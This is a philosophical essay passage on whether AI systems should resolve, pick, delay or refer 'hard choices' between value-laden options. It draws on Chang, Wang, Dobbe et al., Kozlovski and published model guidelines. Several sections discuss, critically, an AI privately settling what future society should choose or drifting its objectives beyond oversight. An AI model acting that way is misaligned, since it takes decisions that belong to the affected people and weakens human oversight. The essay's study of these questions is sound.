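An AI that could commit to an option would not need to refer the choice back to people. Laitinen and Sahlgren argue that robots can't commit, because they have no will and no autonomy that others ought to respect. A robot may end up doing one thing rather than another, but this does not create a reason the way a promise does. A company also has no will in the ordinary sense, but it can bind itself by contract through people with the authority to sign for it. The example therefore doesn't show that a robot could commit by itself, and it leaves open who could commit on the robot's behalf.

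Laitinen and Sahlgren doubt that designers could commit on a robot's behalf. A robot with a built-in preference for one kind of option would no longer recognise the choice as hard. Its designers may also lack the standing to commit, just as nobody can make a meeting's decision before the meeting takes place. They could influence the outcome without having that standing, as someone who builds a faulty voting machine has power over an election without exercising the citizens' right to vote. Users could adjust the robot's settings to match their own values, but those values would lead to hard choices too.

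Wang calls it "resolving" when people deliberate and come to prefer an option without learning any new facts. He thinks AI agents can't do this because they can't revise their objectives the way people revise their ends. Some experimental systems modify their own reward models, but only within a learning procedure that humans designed for human purposes.

Wang is unsure that developers should build an agent that resolves hard choices, even if they could. Its objectives might drift away from ours and become harder to trace, and people may want to make some trade-offs between values themselves. Developers could let the agent revise its objectives only within limits, but he thinks this may be hard to distinguish from full autonomy. The two futures support his view. An AI that moved its weight on length from 0.49 to 0.51 would stay well within the permissible range, but everyone would get Long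 Lives instead of Linked Minds.

On the other side, Wang argues that a random draw partly releases an agent from responsibility, because it cuts the link between the agent's internal states and what it does. If people ever hold AI agents responsible for hard choices, those agents will have to resolve them instead of picking. He calls this a big "if", because most philosophers doubt that machines can be accountable at all.

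### Decisions that are too fast or too many

Wang's practical objection to Chang is that people often build automated systems so that they don't have to decide. A driverless car may face many hard choices about how to spread risk among road users, and it would be dangerous for the car to hand each choice to its passenger. He expects the same problem in trading, healthcare and war.

Referral can also fail when there are too many choices for people to handle. Laitinen and Sahlgren imagine a delivery robot that stops and phones its user whenever it faces a hard choice. If each robot in a fleet of 10,000 did this once an hour, people would have to answer 240,000 calls a day. At a minute a call, that would take 500 people working eight-hour shifts.

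Chang's theory is less rigid than the instruction to halt suggests. She says only that the relation between the options never permits a coin toss, and she mentions saving time as a different kind of reason for one. Avoiding a collision would surely be a better reason. People can also decide on a policy once instead of ruling on every case, as American policymakers could with the rules for sharing livers. A policy will leave some hard cases open, but people will have to be consulted far less often.

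None of this counts against referring the two futures, which call for one decision, and probably not within seconds.

### Asking the people affected

An AI that refers a choice back to people needs to know which people to ask. Chang's examples mostly involve one person choosing about her own life. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2021) applies her idea to groups whose members have different interests and unequal power, and concludes that hard choices in designing AI are political.

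Dobbe and colleagues start from the vagueness of words like "safe". Developers need to define the word before they can build a safe system, and Dobbe and colleagues argue that mathematics alone can't supply the definition. They distinguish normative uncertainty, where a system has yet to learn something about its environment, from normative indeterminacy, where no standard or consensus exists yet. More data can reduce the uncertainty but not the indeterminacy.

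Dobbe and colleagues then pair three views of vagueness with three ways of getting feedback, and find each way incomplete. People who think vague terms have a hidden boundary try to learn preferences from behaviour, which fails if the behaviour is rare or if watching it would be intrusive. Those who think no single scheme can capture human values favour refusal, as when campaigners reject facial recognition, but it is unclear whether refusal alone leads to anything better. Those who trace vagueness to language try to measure whether outcomes are fair, but somebody must still choose between definitions of fairness. The pairing is loose, since an epistemicist like Williamson thinks nobody can find the hidden boundary by any method, including studying behaviour. Still, it shows why collecting more of one kind of data may not help.

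Dobbe and colleagues propose that, instead of choosing on other people's behalf, developers set up channels through which the people affected can object, both while a system is being designed and once it is in use. Developers should also be ready to reopen the system's specification in response. Following Elizabeth Anderson, Dobbe and colleagues treat dissent as the kind of feedback typical of modern democracies, where it signals that a law needs to change.

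This would work well for a recruitment system, because rejected applicants can complain and the employer can change the criteria. It would work less well for the two futures, because dissent comes too late once a change is irreversible. Most of the people who would live in either future don't exist yet, so they can't object. Ana and Ben may also still disagree after deliberating. A vote would then settle what happens without making either future better, although the losing side would at least have had a say.

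### Whether it matters who picks

If no reason favours either future, it may seem pointless to insist that people rather than an AI pick one. Life in Linked Minds would be the same whoever had picked it. People who tossed a coin would have shaped their future no more than if an AI had tossed it for them. In a vote of billions, each person's influence would be negligible.

By contrast, Chang compares AI to well-meaning parents who choose their child's career, spouse and city. In her interview with Cherwell, she grants that none of these choices has to be a bad one. If the options are on a par, the child could rationally have made the same choices herself. But the child has become the person her parents wanted and has given up some of her own rational agency.

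In *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?*, Kozlovski (2023) goes further and argues that it matters who makes a hard choice because there is no right answer. He rejects two simpler rules. The first reserves all high-stakes decisions for people, but people already let AI drive cars and trade stocks. The second reserves all personal decisions for people, but if there were a correct answer about which job suited you best, it would be absurd to ignore it just because it was about you. He compares a person making an ordinary decision to a detective looking for the answer, and a person making a hard choice to an author writing her own story.

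The comparison with an author applies more to someone who commits than to someone who merely picks. But people can have a complaint even about a mere pick. Suppose two parents can't decide between two names for their daughter, neither of which is better, and a clerk registers one without asking them. The parents haven't lost a better name, and they may come to love the one they got, but the clerk made a decision that was theirs to make. If they had asked the clerk to choose, they would have no complaint.

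This argument from authority supports referring the choice between the two futures to people, because nobody has authorised an AI to make it. But it doesn't require people to pick a future themselves. They could tell the AI to toss a coin, and the result would have an authority that the AI's own coin toss lacked. Chang could accept this if the futures are incomparable but not if they are on a par, since on her view no machine can commit for people. The argument also restricts who may reply, because a developer or a single user has no more right than the AI to choose a future for everyone.

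### Waiting and reversible trials

An AI could also put the choice off. Yudkowsky wanted an AI to leave the problem pending, rather than guess, if it was too uncertain about people's wishes. But delay harms people, as litigants discovered when French courts referred their cases to the legislature. About 60 million people die every year, and each of them might have lived for centuries if Long Lives had come sooner.

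On these scores, waiting is worse than either future unless the delay brings some benefit. The world today has the connection of Long Lives and the lifespans of Linked Minds, so it should score 4 on both connection and lifespan, and 4 overall on every weighting. Both futures score at least 6 overall.

Information is one such benefit. Suppose, as before, that Long Lives will score 12 for length if people stay curious and 7 if they become bored. Suppose also that the two outcomes are equally likely and that researchers could find out which will happen. The overall score counts once for each of the next 1,000 years.

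| Weight on length | Expected score, choosing now | Expected score, choosing after the research | Longest delay worth accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 7.0 | 7.1 | 32 years |
| 0.5 | 6.75 | 7.25 | 154 years |
| 0.6 | 7.3 | 7.4 | 29 years |

A study that took 25 years would be worth waiting for on every permissible weighting. But if everyone already knew that Long Lives would score 9, they would lose 2.5 to 3 points for each year they waited for the study, with no benefit.

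Delay can still be useful in a gap because it gives people time to organise a vote, or to invent a third future that combines more of what the other two offer. But if one of the futures becomes impossible in the meantime, people get the other by default.

Trials also have drawbacks. Because volunteers couldn't give back shared memories, a cautious trial would share only moods and leave out much of what makes Linked Minds distinctive. Even so, it would produce results far sooner than any trial of Long Lives, so a society that relied on trials would learn a lot about Linked Minds and hardly anything about Long Lives. Volunteers would also tend to be people who already liked the idea, and any children they had during the trial would not have volunteered.

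### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

AI companies already publish instructions that bear on these questions. In October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human values so that they can use good judgement where their instructions run out, without departing from what people intend or escaping their oversight.

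*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the passage closest to the case of the two futures. In that passage, OpenAI warns that a model undermines human agency if it privately decides what someone "really" wants, or "what future society should choose". The model may consider how a user would respond to relevant information or more time for thought, and may raise such points with her, but it must not treat its prediction of what she might eventually decide "as a decision the user has already made". OpenAI applies the same approach to instructions from developers and from OpenAI itself.

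This is close to Chang's distinction between predicting a commitment and making one. It also gives a model's predictions the same advisory role that Carlsmith gives to idealised selves. According to Mowshowitz, a model following the Spec should check with a user who might not endorse her own request on reflection, and should ask for clarification when necessary. But he complains that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers and so don't show a model what to do in difficult cases. A gap is one of these difficult cases, because it has no determinate answer.

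A model that refers a choice under these instructions will usually refer it to its user. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes the chain of command, in which OpenAI writes the Spec and sets boundaries, developers direct applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both. OpenAI defends this arrangement in *Our approach to the Model Spec*, arguing that if it trained models to decide which instructions to obey by its own view of what is good for society, it would be settling moral questions on a very broad scale. The chain works well when a user is choosing her own career, but badly if she asks for help in bringing about Linked Minds, because that decision isn't hers alone. The Spec's other values may help here, since OpenAI also wants its models to consider the circumstances of everyone affected.

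Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the values and behaviour Anthropic intends for its model Claude, and is the final authority on them. The Decoder quotes Anthropic as saying that models in novel situations should "apply broad principles rather than mechanically following specific rules". Anthropic keeps rigid rules only for a few absolute prohibitions. It argues that a rule such as always recommending professional help in emotional conversations could teach Claude to care more about following procedure than about helping.

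Broad principles are a good guide when they favour the same option. When they conflict, as they do over the two futures, a model confident in its judgement could reach a verdict that the principles don't support. The Decoder also reports that Anthropic puts safety ahead of ethics for now. A Claude model that believed it had found the better future would therefore still have a reason not to impose it.
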